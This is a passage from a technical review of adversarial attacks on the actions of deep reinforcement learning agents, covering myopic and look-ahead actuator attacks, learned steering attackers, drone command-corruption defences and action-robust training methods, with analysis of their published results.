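$$\pi_h(\cdot\mid s)=\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)$$

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* uses this identity to treat attacks on observations and attacks on actions as changes to the policy. They differ in which changes the attacker can make. Take an agent without memory that outputs one definite action. Let $B(s)$ be the set of observations within the budget, and let $b$ be the most by which an attacker can change the action itself. The attacker can then cause the following actions:

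$$\text{through the observation: }\{\pi(\hat s):\hat s\in B(s)\},\qquad\text{through the action: }\{a:\|a-\pi(s)\|\le b\}$$

In the small network used earlier to explain convex relaxation, the true observation led to a torque of 0.5, and false observations within the budget could produce any torque from 0.3 to 0.5. An attacker who can change the torque itself by up to 0.2 can produce anything from 0.3 to 0.7, which includes all of those values. If the limit is 0.1, the range is only 0.4 to 0.6, so each attacker can cause some actions that the other can't.

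If in every state the action attacker can cause any action that the observation attacker can, the worst action attack does at least as much damage as the worst observation attack. An agent that withstands the action attack therefore withstands the observation attack, but the reverse isn't true. For example, every action the SA-DQN agent took in the Pong test games was certified, but it would still lose if someone swapped "up" and "down" after the network had chosen.

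If an agent has memory, a false observation also affects its later actions by changing what it remembers. But the false observation still affects the environment only through the agent's actions.

### Moving the gradient from the observation to the action

An attack that lowers the Q-value through the observation multiplies the gradient of the policy by the gradient of the Q-value with respect to the action. An attacker who controls the motor needs only the latter:

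$$\tilde a^{\,k+1}=\Pi\Big(\tilde a^{\,k}-\eta\,\nabla_a Q(s,\tilde a^{\,k})\Big)$$

This is still projected gradient descent, and $\Pi$ still moves the result back inside the budget. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses it to find the worst disturbance of an action, with the usual separate limit on how much each number in the action can change.

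The training problem keeps its two layers as well. Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020), in *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training*, set the min-max problem for classifiers beside its counterpart for actions:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(s,a)}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\mathcal B}R(s_t,\,a_t+\delta_t)\Big]$$

The attacker solves the inner problem by choosing disturbances from the allowed set $\mathcal B$ that lower the reward $R$, and training solves the outer problem by adjusting the policy's weights $\theta$.

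In one respect the agent's problem becomes easier. It always sees the true state, so the attacker's effect is the same as a change in how the environment responds:

$$p_\delta(s'\mid s,a)=p(s'\mid s,\,a+\delta)$$

Nie and colleagues prove that repeatedly evaluating and improving a policy leads to an optimal one if the computation is exact. No such guarantee is possible when the attacker falsifies observations, since the three-state example had no optimal memoryless policy.

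Actions are harder to attack than observations in that an action contains few numbers. With two numbers, a perturbation that matches the signs of weights of equal size is only $\sqrt2\approx1.4$ times as strong as random noise, compared with 168 times for a stack of Atari frames. The attacker can't combine thousands of invisible changes, so the changes to an action must be large compared with its range.

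### How an attacker reaches the actuators

Wu and colleagues credit Lee, Ghadai and colleagues (2019), in *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, with first extending attacks from observations to actions, although that paper's own overview lists an earlier method that disturbs actions during training. Its attacker can

- change the agent's actions within a budget;
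- run the environment in which the agent trained;
- read the weights of the agent's network.

The budget may represent a physical limit, such as the energy needed to influence a motor, or the largest change that would go unnoticed. The agent has no active defence.

Salehi and Pattabiraman (2026), in *ASGARD*, describe how such an attack could happen on a drone. The policy writes its commands to memory, and the actuators read them a moment later. A developer can store the network's weights in read-only memory, but the commands change at every step and have to stay in writable memory. An attacker who exploits a memory-corruption bug can add a bias $b_t$ in between:

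$$\tilde a_t=a_t+b_t$$

A check of the sensors or the policy's inputs would find nothing wrong at that moment, and the attack becomes visible only when the drone moves.

### The myopic attack

Lee and colleagues first consider an attacker who plans one step at a time. Their myopic action space (MAS) attack looks for the disturbance that most reduces the reward from now to the end of the episode, on the assumption that the agent acts undisturbed from the next step on. That reward is the true Q-value of the disturbed action, so the attacker's problem is

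$$\min_{\|\delta_t\|_p\le b}\;Q^\pi(s_t,\,a_t+\delta_t)$$

This has the same blind spot as Robust Sarsa, which also ignores attacks after the current step. At each step the attacker

1. reads the action $a_t$ that the agent has chosen;
2. takes one or more gradient steps that lower the expected reward;
3. subtracts $a_t$ from the result to get the disturbance;
4. shrinks the disturbance to fit the budget and adds it to the action.

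With one gradient step, the procedure resembles FGSM but uses the gradient itself, not just its sign. With several steps, it corresponds to iterated FGSM. The norm determines how the disturbance is divided among the actuators. Suppose the gradient steps give changes of 0.9 and 1.2 for two engines, and the budget is 1. The $\ell_2$ projection scales both down in proportion, to 0.6 and 0.8. The $\ell_1$ projection subtracts the same amount, 0.55, from each, leaving 0.35 and 0.65, and would reduce a small enough change to zero.

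The attacker has no formula for the future reward, so Lee and colleagues use the agent's own network as a stand-in. The attacker lowers the network's estimate of the Q-value if the agent learns Q-values, or the probability of the action if it is a PPO agent, assuming that likely actions earn more reward.

An action's probability is a poor guide to the direction in which to push it. A PPO agent usually draws its action from a normal distribution, which is symmetric about the mean. If the mean thrust is 0.2, an attacker who tries to lower the probability will push a draw of 0.3 up and a draw of 0.1 down. Near the ground, too little thrust may cause a crash while too much only wastes fuel, but the distribution doesn't reflect this difference.

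The Q-values in these tests had a similar defect because they came from normalised advantage functions, a method for continuous actions in which the Q-value falls off symmetrically around the best action. Either stand-in can indicate which engine the agent controls most precisely, but not in which direction to disturb it. A separately trained critic, like the one in Robust Sarsa, could supply the direction.

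The paper includes a theorem that gradient descent on an imperfect stand-in still ends near a local minimum of the true reward, provided the errors are random, independent and zero on average. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that independence is hard to verify. If the stand-in always has the wrong shape, its errors don't meet these conditions.

### Spreading one budget over time

The look-ahead action space (LAS) attack has a total budget $B$ for a window of $H$ steps, and the attacker decides how much of it to use at each step. To do this, the attacker

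1. makes a copy of the agent and its environment and brings the copy to the current state;
2. lets the copy play to the end of the window, and computes a disturbance for each step as in the myopic attack;
3. lists the sizes of these disturbances and shrinks them until the whole list fits the budget;
4. adds the disturbance for the current step to the agent's real action;
5. subtracts its size from the budget, shortens the window by one step, and plans again.

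When the window ends, a new one begins with a full budget. Replanning at every step limits the effect of a wrong forecast, as in the luring attack of Lin and colleagues.

The forecast is more limited than the name suggests because, in the published procedure, the copy moves with the agent's undisturbed actions. The attacker therefore learns where the agent would go without an attack. This helps the attacker identify moments when a disturbance will have a large effect, but it doesn't reveal a series of individually harmless pushes that would together take a robot over a cliff. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning could discover such a series.

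The method also needs a good simulator. The program replays every action since the start of the episode to bring the copy to the current state. At step 1,000, it must simulate 999 steps before it can start planning, and the replays total about half a million steps over the episode. Lee and colleagues point out that direct access to the agent's current state would avoid the replay.

### What the attacks did to a lunar lander

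The main experiments used a PPO agent in Lunar Lander, where each action consists of two numbers between −1 and 1. One controls the main engine, which is off for values up to 0 and runs at 50% to 100% power for values above 0. The other controls the side engines. Lee and colleagues ran ten episodes per setting and gave the myopic attack an equal share of the budget, $b=B/H$, at every step.

| Total budget $B$ | Myopic budget per step, $H=5$ | Myopic budget per step, $H=10$ |
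|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

With a budget of 3 over five steps, only the look-ahead attack lowered the agent's reward. With a budget of 5, the myopic attack also lowered it clearly, and the look-ahead attack lowered it severely. Spreading the same budget over ten steps generally weakened both attacks. The paper shows these results as box plots without giving averages, but Tan and colleagues report that a myopic attack with a budget of 1 cut another PPO lander's average reward from 2.21 to 0.74. A perfect landing scores between 2.5 and 3, and a score below 1 means that the lander crashed or flew out of the frame.

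These are large disturbances. A change of 1 is half an engine's range, and even 0.3 can switch off a main engine that was running at well over half power. The results show that an agent can be vulnerable to a moderately faulty or hijacked engine, but not that it has the extreme sensitivity Huang and colleagues found with changes of 0.001 per pixel.

The look-ahead attack's advantage may come partly from using more of its budget early, not only from looking ahead. If all the planned disturbances in a five-step window are equally large, the $\ell_2$ limit over time gives the current step $B/\sqrt5$, or 45% of the budget. The program then subtracts this and plans again, so the following steps get about 28%, 16%, 8% and 3%. The attack therefore starts each window with a disturbance more than twice as large as the myopic attack's 20%, whatever the forecast contains. A test that used this fixed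 schedule without a forecast would separate the two effects.

Timing mattered, however. An $\ell_1$ limit over time concentrated the budget in a few strong bursts. These tended to switch off the main engine, but the lander could often fire it again before hitting the ground. The $\ell_2$ limit produced weaker but more frequent disturbances, which did more damage because the agent had no time to recover. Kos and Song's Pong agent also recovered when the attack altered only every tenth frame.

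The attacker directed most of the disturbance at the main engine in nearly every episode. In one episode, the lander touched down, then lifted off again and hovered until time ran out, using up fuel. Lee and colleagues suggest using the attack to find an agent's most vulnerable actuators. Because the stand-ins are symmetric, the attack may instead find the actuators that the agent controls most precisely, which are not necessarily the ones where an error does the most harm.

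The look-ahead attack was also generally stronger on a two-legged walker and three MuJoCo robots, but at large budgets the myopic attack did nearly as much harm. The attacks did more harm to agents trained with double DQN, a variant of DQN, than to PPO agents. The researchers suspect this is because PPO agents train with some randomness in their own actions.

### Steering a robot without its weights

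The network's Q-values or probabilities do little to help an attacker who wants to lead a robot to a particular place, because they describe only the robot's own task. *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues, 2020) therefore trains the attacker with reinforcement learning. As in SA-RL, the victim's policy is fixed and forms part of the attacker's environment. The attacker needs a working copy of the victim and its surroundings but not the network's weights or design.

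The tests used two simulated robots that drive to randomly placed goals. At each step, the attacker receives the victim's action and the distance to the attacker's goal, then outputs a disturbance to add to the action. The attacker's reward is how much closer the robot has moved to the attacker's goal, or 1 on arrival, with a penalty of 1 whenever the robot reaches its own goal. A second version of the attacker also receives everything the victim observes. Both versions learn with PPO for 5 million steps.

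The table gives the average number of goals reached per 1,000-step episode when the two goals were at least 1.0 apart. Each cell shows the attacker's goals, then the robot's own.

| Attacker reads | Point robot | Car robot |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's actions only | 11.28 / 0.50 | 5.20 / 4.54 |
| Victim's actions and observations | 5.88 / 2.32 | 1.52 / 3.12 |

On the point robot, the attacker that read only actions chose the destination about 96% of the time. The car has more complex dynamics and was harder for the attacker to steer.

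Attackers given more information did worse, apparently because their training failed more often. The extra readings can't weaken the best possible attacker, since it could ignore them. On the point robot, four of five attackers learned successfully from actions alone, compared with two of five that also read the observations. A developer testing a robot should therefore train several attackers and keep the best.

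A victim that observes accurately can also correct for the attacker's disturbances. If the attacker turns the robot left, the robot's next observation shows the error and the policy turns it back to the right. Lee and colleagues argue that this makes it harder to steer a victim by disturbing its actions than by falsifying its observations, because false observations can also hide the error.

Resistance varied widely across 20 car policies trained from different starting weights, and those that most often chose the extreme commands −1 and 1 were the hardest for an attacker to steer. The limits of the motors may explain this. If the attacker can change a command by up to 1 and the motor can't go beyond −1 or 1, a command of 1 can fall to 0 but never reverse, whereas a command of 0.3 can become −0.7. However, constant switching between extremes wears out real machines, and it is nearly the opposite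 of the smooth behaviour that protects against false observations.

### Why a smoother policy doesn't help with a faulty motor

The two problems differ for a drone that has to hold a straight course. Let $s$ be its distance from the course in metres, and let a command $a$ move it back by $a$ metres, so that $s_{t+1}=s_t-a_t$. The policy is $a=ks$, with $k$ between 0 and 1. A small $k$ makes the policy smooth, because a change in the reading changes the command only slightly.

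If the reading is too high by $\epsilon$, the command changes by $k\epsilon$. If the actuator adds an error $b$, the executed command changes by $b$, whatever $k$ is. When the errors persist, the drone's position follows

$$\text{false reading: } s_{t+1}=(1-k)s_t-k\epsilon,\qquad\text{faulty actuator: } s_{t+1}=(1-k)s_t-b$$

and it settles at a distance of $\epsilon$ from the course in the case of the false reading, and $b/k$ in the case of the faulty actuator. The table uses a reading error of 0.2 and an actuator error of 0.1.

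| | $k=0.5$ | $k=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Change in each command, false reading | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Change in each command, faulty actuator | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Final distance from course, false reading | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Final distance from course, faulty actuator | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Lowering $k$ to 0.1 makes each command five times less sensitive to a false reading. The drone then drifts more slowly, which helps if the attack is brief, but a permanent error eventually takes it just as far off course. Against the faulty actuator, the smoother policy is five times worse because it corrects too weakly. Training against the worst actuator error would push $k$ towards 1, whereas a smoothness penalty pushes it towards 0.

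The SA penalty of Zhang and colleagues gives no direct protection against disturbed actions, because it compares the policy's outputs on true and false observations, and an actuator error changes neither output. The reasoning behind their bound still applies, since a small enough change in the executed actions can reduce return by only a limited amount. But the attacker now sets the size of that change, so training can't reduce it by making the network less sensitive.

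Most run-time defences fail because the attacker changes the action after the policy has chosen it. A filter that repairs observations doesn't help when the observations are intact. A certificate that the policy will choose "down" doesn't cover what the motor then does, and the guarantee from policy smoothing assumes that the attacker's whole budget goes into the observations. Training against disturbed observations may still help indirectly. In the RobustRLlib benchmark, ATLA with memory and the SA penalty did best under disturbed actions too, perhaps because those agents had practised recovering from bad moves.

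A policy can defend against action attacks even though it can't shrink the error they cause. In the drone example, it can correct for the error more or less strongly, and a walking robot can keep further from a cliff. The survey *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning (2020)* reports the overly pessimistic speculation that nobody can defend against these attacks, since the disturbance doesn't depend on the policy, although a falling reward would reveal them.

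Salehi and Pattabiraman tested how well ARMOR, a defence against false sensor readings, works when commands are corrupted. ARMOR trains a drone's policy with extra information about the attack, then trains a second network to work without that information. They compared ARMOR with an ordinary agent and with ASGARD, their own method, which adds a small network to correct each command before the actuators receive it. The figures are percentages of simulated missions completed.

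| Corrupted command | Ordinary agent | ARMOR | ASGARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 18 | 25 | 95 |
| Roll | 19 | 23 | 94 |
| Thrust | 61 | 68 | 97 |
| Gain (overall speed) | 64 | 85 | 94 |
| All four | 0 | 0 | 67 |

ARMOR averaged about 50% when the attacker corrupted one command, only ten percentage points more than the ordinary agent. Its training had included information about action attacks, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain its failures. The tests covered only one simulated quadcopter.

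ASGARD's advantage depends on where the attacker changes the command. The correcting network receives an internal summary of the drone's situation that the attacker can't alter, so it can estimate the policy's original command. If the attacker overwrites the command after this network has corrected it, the actuators still receive the attacker's version.

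## How are agents trained to withstand disturbed actions, and does it work?

Developers let an adversary interfere with an agent's actions during training, much as ATLA does with observations, so that the agent learns to correct for disturbed actions or to avoid places where they would be disastrous.

### Pushing the robot

In an early example, *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues trained simulated robots while a second network, the adversary, applied physical forces to them. Both sides learn by reinforcement learning. The robot earns the reward $r$ and the adversary earns $-r$, so training is a zero-sum game, where each side gains exactly what the other loses.

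The researchers tested the finished policies by training new adversaries against them in five MuJoCo tasks. Robots that had trained with pushes did better than those that hadn't, as one would expect when the test adversary is so similar to the training one. The researchers also tested the robots with different masses and amounts of friction.

A force can disturb a robot in ways that a faulty motor can't, such as by pushing it sideways at a joint that only bends forwards. But the developer has to control the simulator and decide where and how hard the adversary may push.

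### Two ways to interfere with an action

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, moved the disturbance into the action itself. The developer then has only one number to choose, $\alpha$, which lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much control the adversary has. If the agent chooses $a$ and the adversary chooses $\bar a$, the environment carries out $\tilde a$, and there are two rules for combining them:

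$$\text{probabilistic: }\tilde a=\begin{cases}a&\text{with probability }1-\alpha\\ \bar a&\text{with probability }\alpha\end{cases}\qquad\qquad\text{noisy: }\tilde a=(1-\alpha)\,a+\alpha\,\bar a$$

The first decision problem is the probabilistic action-robust MDP (PR-MDP), and the second is the noisy action-robust MDP (NR-MDP). The adversary chooses the "noise" in the second, so it isn't random.

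Suppose $\alpha=0.1$ and a motor accepts commands from −1 to 1. The agent always chooses 1 and the adversary always chooses −1. In the probabilistic version, the motor receives 1 at about nine steps in ten and −1 at the rest. In the noisy version, it receives 0.8 at every step. Tessler and colleagues compare the first to a sudden push and the second to a constant force, such as the extra weight when a robot is heavier than its simulated model.

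In both versions, the agent looks for the policy with the highest return under the worst adversary:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\bar\pi}\;\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,r(s_t,\tilde a_t)\Big]$$

### A one-step example

The two versions can require different kinds of policy. Tessler and colleagues show this with a single-state problem in which the agent and the adversary each choose a number between −1 and 1, and the reward is the square of the executed action, $\tilde a^2$. The reward is therefore highest when the executed action is −1 or 1, and zero when it is 0.

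Let $\alpha=0.2$. The table gives the expected reward under the worst adversary.

| Agent's policy | Probabilistic version | Noisy version |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose 1 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80 | (0.8 − 0.2)² = 0.36 |
| Toss a coin between 1 and −1 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

In the probabilistic version, the adversary can do no worse than choose 0 when its turn comes, and tossing a coin gains the agent nothing. In the noisy version, an adversary who knows that the agent will choose 1 pushes the other way. If the agent tosses a coin, the adversary doesn't know which way to push. Its choice $\bar a$ leads to an average reward of

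$$\tfrac12(0.8+0.2\,\bar a)^2+\tfrac12(-0.8+0.2\,\bar a)^2=0.64+0.04\,\bar a^2$$

Any push that weakens one outcome strengthens the other by more, so the adversary does best by choosing 0. The agent can't do better than 0.64 either, because an adversary that always chooses 0 limits every policy to $0.8^2 = 0.64$.

Flipping a coin helps the agent only if the adversary must choose before seeing the result. That is the case in the definition by Tessler and colleagues, where the adversary's choice depends only on the state. The myopic attacker of Lee and colleagues, however, sees the agent's action first. It would answer 1 with −1 and −1 with 1, leaving a reward of 0.36 either way, so always choosing 1 would be as good as any other policy.

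### Why seeing the true state matters

In the probabilistic version, a deterministic policy is always good enough. The value of a state splits into one part for the agent and one for the adversary:

$$v(s)=(1-\alpha)\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\,v(s')\Big]+\alpha\min_{\bar a}\Big[r(s,\bar a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\,v(s')\Big]$$

Neither side needs to guess what the other will do at this step, so the agent has no reason to be unpredictable. Its best policy can still differ from the ordinary one, because $v(s')$ accounts for future interference and so is low near dangers such as a cliff.

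In the noisy version, the two choices combine into one action and don't separate like this, so the best policy may have to be random. Both versions still have a memoryless policy that is best from every state. If an attacker can falsify the agent's observations, there may be no such policy, as the earlier three-state example showed.

The same three states show where the difference comes from. Suppose the agent sees the true state, but an adversary takes over its action with probability $\alpha$. The agent should move on in $S_1$ and stay in the other two states, which earns 1 per step without interference. The adversary should do the opposite. The agent then earns $1-\alpha$ per step on average wherever it starts. With $\alpha=0.1$ and a discount factor of 0.99, each state has a value of 90.

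This policy is best for every value of $\alpha$, so a best policy exists however strong the adversary is. It exists because the agent can choose a separate action for each state. When the adversary could disguise the states, the agent had to use the same rule for all three.

Tessler and colleagues also prove that the probabilistic version is a special case of the robust MDP, in which an adversary picks the worst environment from a set. Choosing $\alpha$ is enough to define that set. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) points out that the set is closely related to those defined by total variation distance, the measure used in the SA bound. An adversary who takes over with probability 0.1 can change the action probabilities by at most 0.1 in that measure. However, the set leaves out any disturbance that the robot's own motors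 couldn't produce, such as the sideways push.

### From the exact method to robots

For small problems, Tessler and colleagues give a procedure that provably finds the solution to the probabilistic version. It finds the agent's best policy against the current adversary, shifts the adversary part of the way towards its most harmful reply, and repeats. For robots, they adapted DDPG into a method called AR-DDPG, which trains three networks:

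- a critic learns the Q-values of the agent and adversary acting together;
- the agent's network follows the critic's gradient towards higher Q-values;
- the adversary's network follows it towards lower ones.

The proof no longer applies with neural networks. DDPG's policy is also deterministic, so it can't learn to choose actions at random, which the noisy version may require. In the one-step example, it could reach 0.36 but not 0.64.

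They tuned the method on Hopper by trying five values of $\alpha$, four ratios of agent updates to adversary updates, and three kinds of exploration, with five random seeds for each setting. The probabilistic version worked best with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.15. The noisy version was often competitive, but small changes in its settings could alter its return drastically.

Tessler and colleagues then used the settings chosen on Hopper for other MuJoCo robots. In most tasks, both versions did better than ordinary DDPG, even with no disturbance. The probabilistic version did worse than DDPG at balancing a pole. They suggest that the settings didn't suit the task, or that the adversary was too strong for the agent to learn to balance at all.

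However, these tests only changed the robot's mass or replaced some of its actions with random ones. The results are good evidence that the training helps with inaccurate simulators and occasional random errors, but they don't show how the agents would perform against an adversary who deliberately picks the worst actions.

One possible explanation for the higher return without disturbances is that the adversary makes the agent explore more. With the probabilistic version, agents beat the baseline even without the usual exploration noise. To test this explanation, the researchers let agents act undisturbed while still training them to maximise the return under interference. In the noisy version, most of the improvement remained, so it came mainly from the changed objective. In the probabilistic version, the improvement required both the changed objective and experience with disturbed actions.

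### Training a lunar lander under attack

Tan and colleagues tested their agents against an attacker. They trained PPO agents on Lunar Lander for 15,000 episodes while Lee and colleagues' myopic attack altered every action with a budget of 1. The disturbance had an $\ell_1$ limit for seven agents and an $\ell_2$ limit for another seven.

| Limit | Training | Reward without attack | Reward under attack |
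|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | Ordinary | 2.21 | 0.74 |
| $\ell_1$ | Under attack | 2.21 | 2.39 |
| $\ell_2$ | Ordinary | 2.21 | 0.60 |
| $\ell_2$ | Under attack | 1.74 | 2.00 |

Training under attack more than made up for the damage in the first case and made up for most of it in the second. Learning was harder under the $\ell_2$ limit, with rewards levelling off after about 9,000 episodes instead of 4,500. Tan and colleagues attribute this to $\ell_2$ attacks spreading more evenly over both engines. The $\ell_2$ attacker is also stronger at the same budget, because it can change both engines by 0.71 each, compared with 0.5 each under the $\ell_1$ limit.

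Both groups of trained agents scored higher under attack than without it, by 0.18 and 0.26. These differences are small compared with the spread between landings, about 0.5 to 0.6, so they may be due to chance. But they could also arise if the agents had come to rely on how the attacker behaves, as the agent in the three-state example did.

The results cover only the attack used in training, and that attack has no way to determine which direction does more harm. An attacker that had learned from reward when to cut the engine would be a harder test. Tan and colleagues leave other attacks to future work.

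### Fine-tuning against an attacker that steers

Lee and colleagues tried to defend driving robots against their own learned attacker, which reads a robot's commands and steers it to a different goal. They compared three ways of training:

- robot and attacker both start untrained and learn together;
- an untrained robot learns against a trained attacker that stays fixed;
- a trained robot continues learning against a trained attacker.

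Only the third made the robots more robust. The table shows the average number of goals reached per 1,000-step episode, for goals at least 1.0 apart.

| Robot | Attacker's goals, under attack | Robot's goals, under attack | Robot's goals, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 10.60 | 0.80 | 11.30 |
| After fine-tuning | 5.68 | 5.48 | 9.18 |

Fine-tuning roughly halved the attacker's success, but the robots reached 19% fewer of their own goals when nobody attacked. The results also varied widely. After fine-tuning, the standard deviation of the robot's own goals under attack was 4.31, nearly as large as the average, and Lee and colleagues report that success depended heavily on the random seed. They suspect that in the failed runs the attack was so strong that the robot never had a good episode to learn from, which would also explain why the untrained robots failed. They suggest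 starting with weak attacks and strengthening them on a fixed schedule.

The fine-tuning was meant to encourage commands at the limits of their range, which make robots harder to steer but wear out real machines.

The improvement also calls for caution because some of it may come from facing an outdated attacker, as with the retrained runner of Gleave and colleagues. Lee and colleagues expect that an attacker would have to retrain after its victim had changed a lot.

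### Adapting the strength of the disturbance

In the noisy version, choosing a fixed $\alpha$ means trading return in the training environment against robustness when the environment changes. Liu, Kuang and Wang (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space*, trained agents with $\alpha=0.2$ and $\alpha=0.01$. Agents trained against the stronger adversary ($\alpha=0.2$) had clearly lower returns on Hopper and HalfCheetah in the training environment, but in most tasks they lost a smaller share of their return when the robot's mass changed.

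Their method, A2P, adjusts $\alpha$ during training. It measures the distance $d$ between the agent's action and the adversary's, and keeps a running average $\bar d$:

$$\bar d\leftarrow\beta\,\bar d+(1-\beta)\,d$$

The formula raises $\alpha$ when the current distance is below the average and lowers it when the distance is above the average. This makes sense because the action changes by $\alpha d$. If the agent chooses 0.5 and the adversary −0.5, an $\alpha$ of 0.1 changes the action by 0.1. If the adversary chooses 0.3 instead, the same $\alpha$ changes it by only 0.02, so a larger $\alpha$ keeps the disturbance from becoming too small. The paper's text describes the opposite rule, with a weaker attack when the two actions are close, so either the formula or the description must be wrong.

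Liu and colleagues added A2P to SAC and compared it with ordinary SAC and with a fixed $\alpha$. They trained five agents per method on each of four robots, then tested them in 121 combinations of mass and friction. A2P did best on all four robots. In the unchanged environment, its return was close to that of ordinary SAC, while a fixed $\alpha$ lowered the return. Adapting $\alpha$ also worked better than drawing it at random.

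However, distance does not measure danger, so A2P would treat a narrow bridge like open terrain. The reward-preserving attacks of Schott and colleagues address this directly but require a second critic. Like Tessler and colleagues, Liu and colleagues tested robustness to changed physics, not to attacks on the actions.

### Does robustness carry over from one kind of disturbance to the other?

An agent that withstands strong enough attacks on its actions also withstands false observations. But training against disturbed actions can make the agent react more strongly to what it observes, and a false observation may then change its actions by more than the training covered. In the earlier drone example with $k=0.5$, a reading that is off by 0.2 changes the command by 0.1, so a drone that can cope with any command error up to 0.1 can also cope with this reading. Training against command errors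 favours a larger $k$, though, and at $k=1$ the same false reading changes the command by 0.2, twice as much as the training covered.

Liu and colleagues ran one test of agents trained to withstand disturbed actions against disturbed observations. They attacked the observations of Hopper agents trained with A2P, using several values of $\beta$. With the best value, 0.5, the return fell from 3,043 to 2,621, a drop of 14%. They don't specify the attack or its budget, and they give no result for ordinary SAC, so we can't tell from this drop whether the training helped.

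One of their settings, $\beta=1$, comes close to the missing comparison. The running average starts at 0 and never changes in this setting, so every distance is above it and the published formula keeps lowering $\alpha$ until the adversary has no influence. If the program followed the formula, this agent trained for some of the time as an ordinary SAC agent would. Its return also fell 14% under attack, from 2,972 to 2,566. This is weak evidence that training against disturbed actions did little to protect against false observations, because the returns under attack had standard deviations of around 800 and the paper doesn't report how fast $\alpha$ fell.

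In the other direction, the best evidence is that ATLA agents did well under disturbed actions in the RobustRLlib benchmark, but the benchmark doesn't separate the effect of their training from the effect of their memory.

In *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Schott, Hajri and Lamprier (2021) follow the gradient of PPO's value estimate to find a nearby observation that looks worse, then change the simulator so that the agent really is in that situation. This gradient makes a weak attack on observations, but they report that training in the changed simulator made agents more robust than training on false observations did. This suggests that practice with false observations is a poor substitute for practice with real disturbances. However, their aim was robustness to changes in the environment, and the comparison doesn't test altered commands.

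Other studies include both kinds of disturbance but don't test transfer between them. Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) found in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* that agents were more robust to disturbed actions than to disturbed observations or altered physics. Methods designed for robustness did about as well as other methods. The ranking of the disturbances depends on their sizes, and there is no natural way to compare the size of an error in a joint angle with that of an error in a motor command. *RobustVLA* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to further train vision-language-action models under five disturbances of the camera image, such as rotation and occlusion, and three of the action.

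There is also less research on disturbed actions than on disturbed observations. *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (2024) describes research on action attacks and defences as limited, and Nie and colleagues still called action robustness less explored in 2025. To test directly whether robustness to one kind of disturbance transfers to the other, researchers could train one group of agents against disturbed observations, one against disturbed actions and one against neither, then attack all three groups in both ways with attackers trained for each agent. No published study with this full design turned up among work through 2026, although one may exist.
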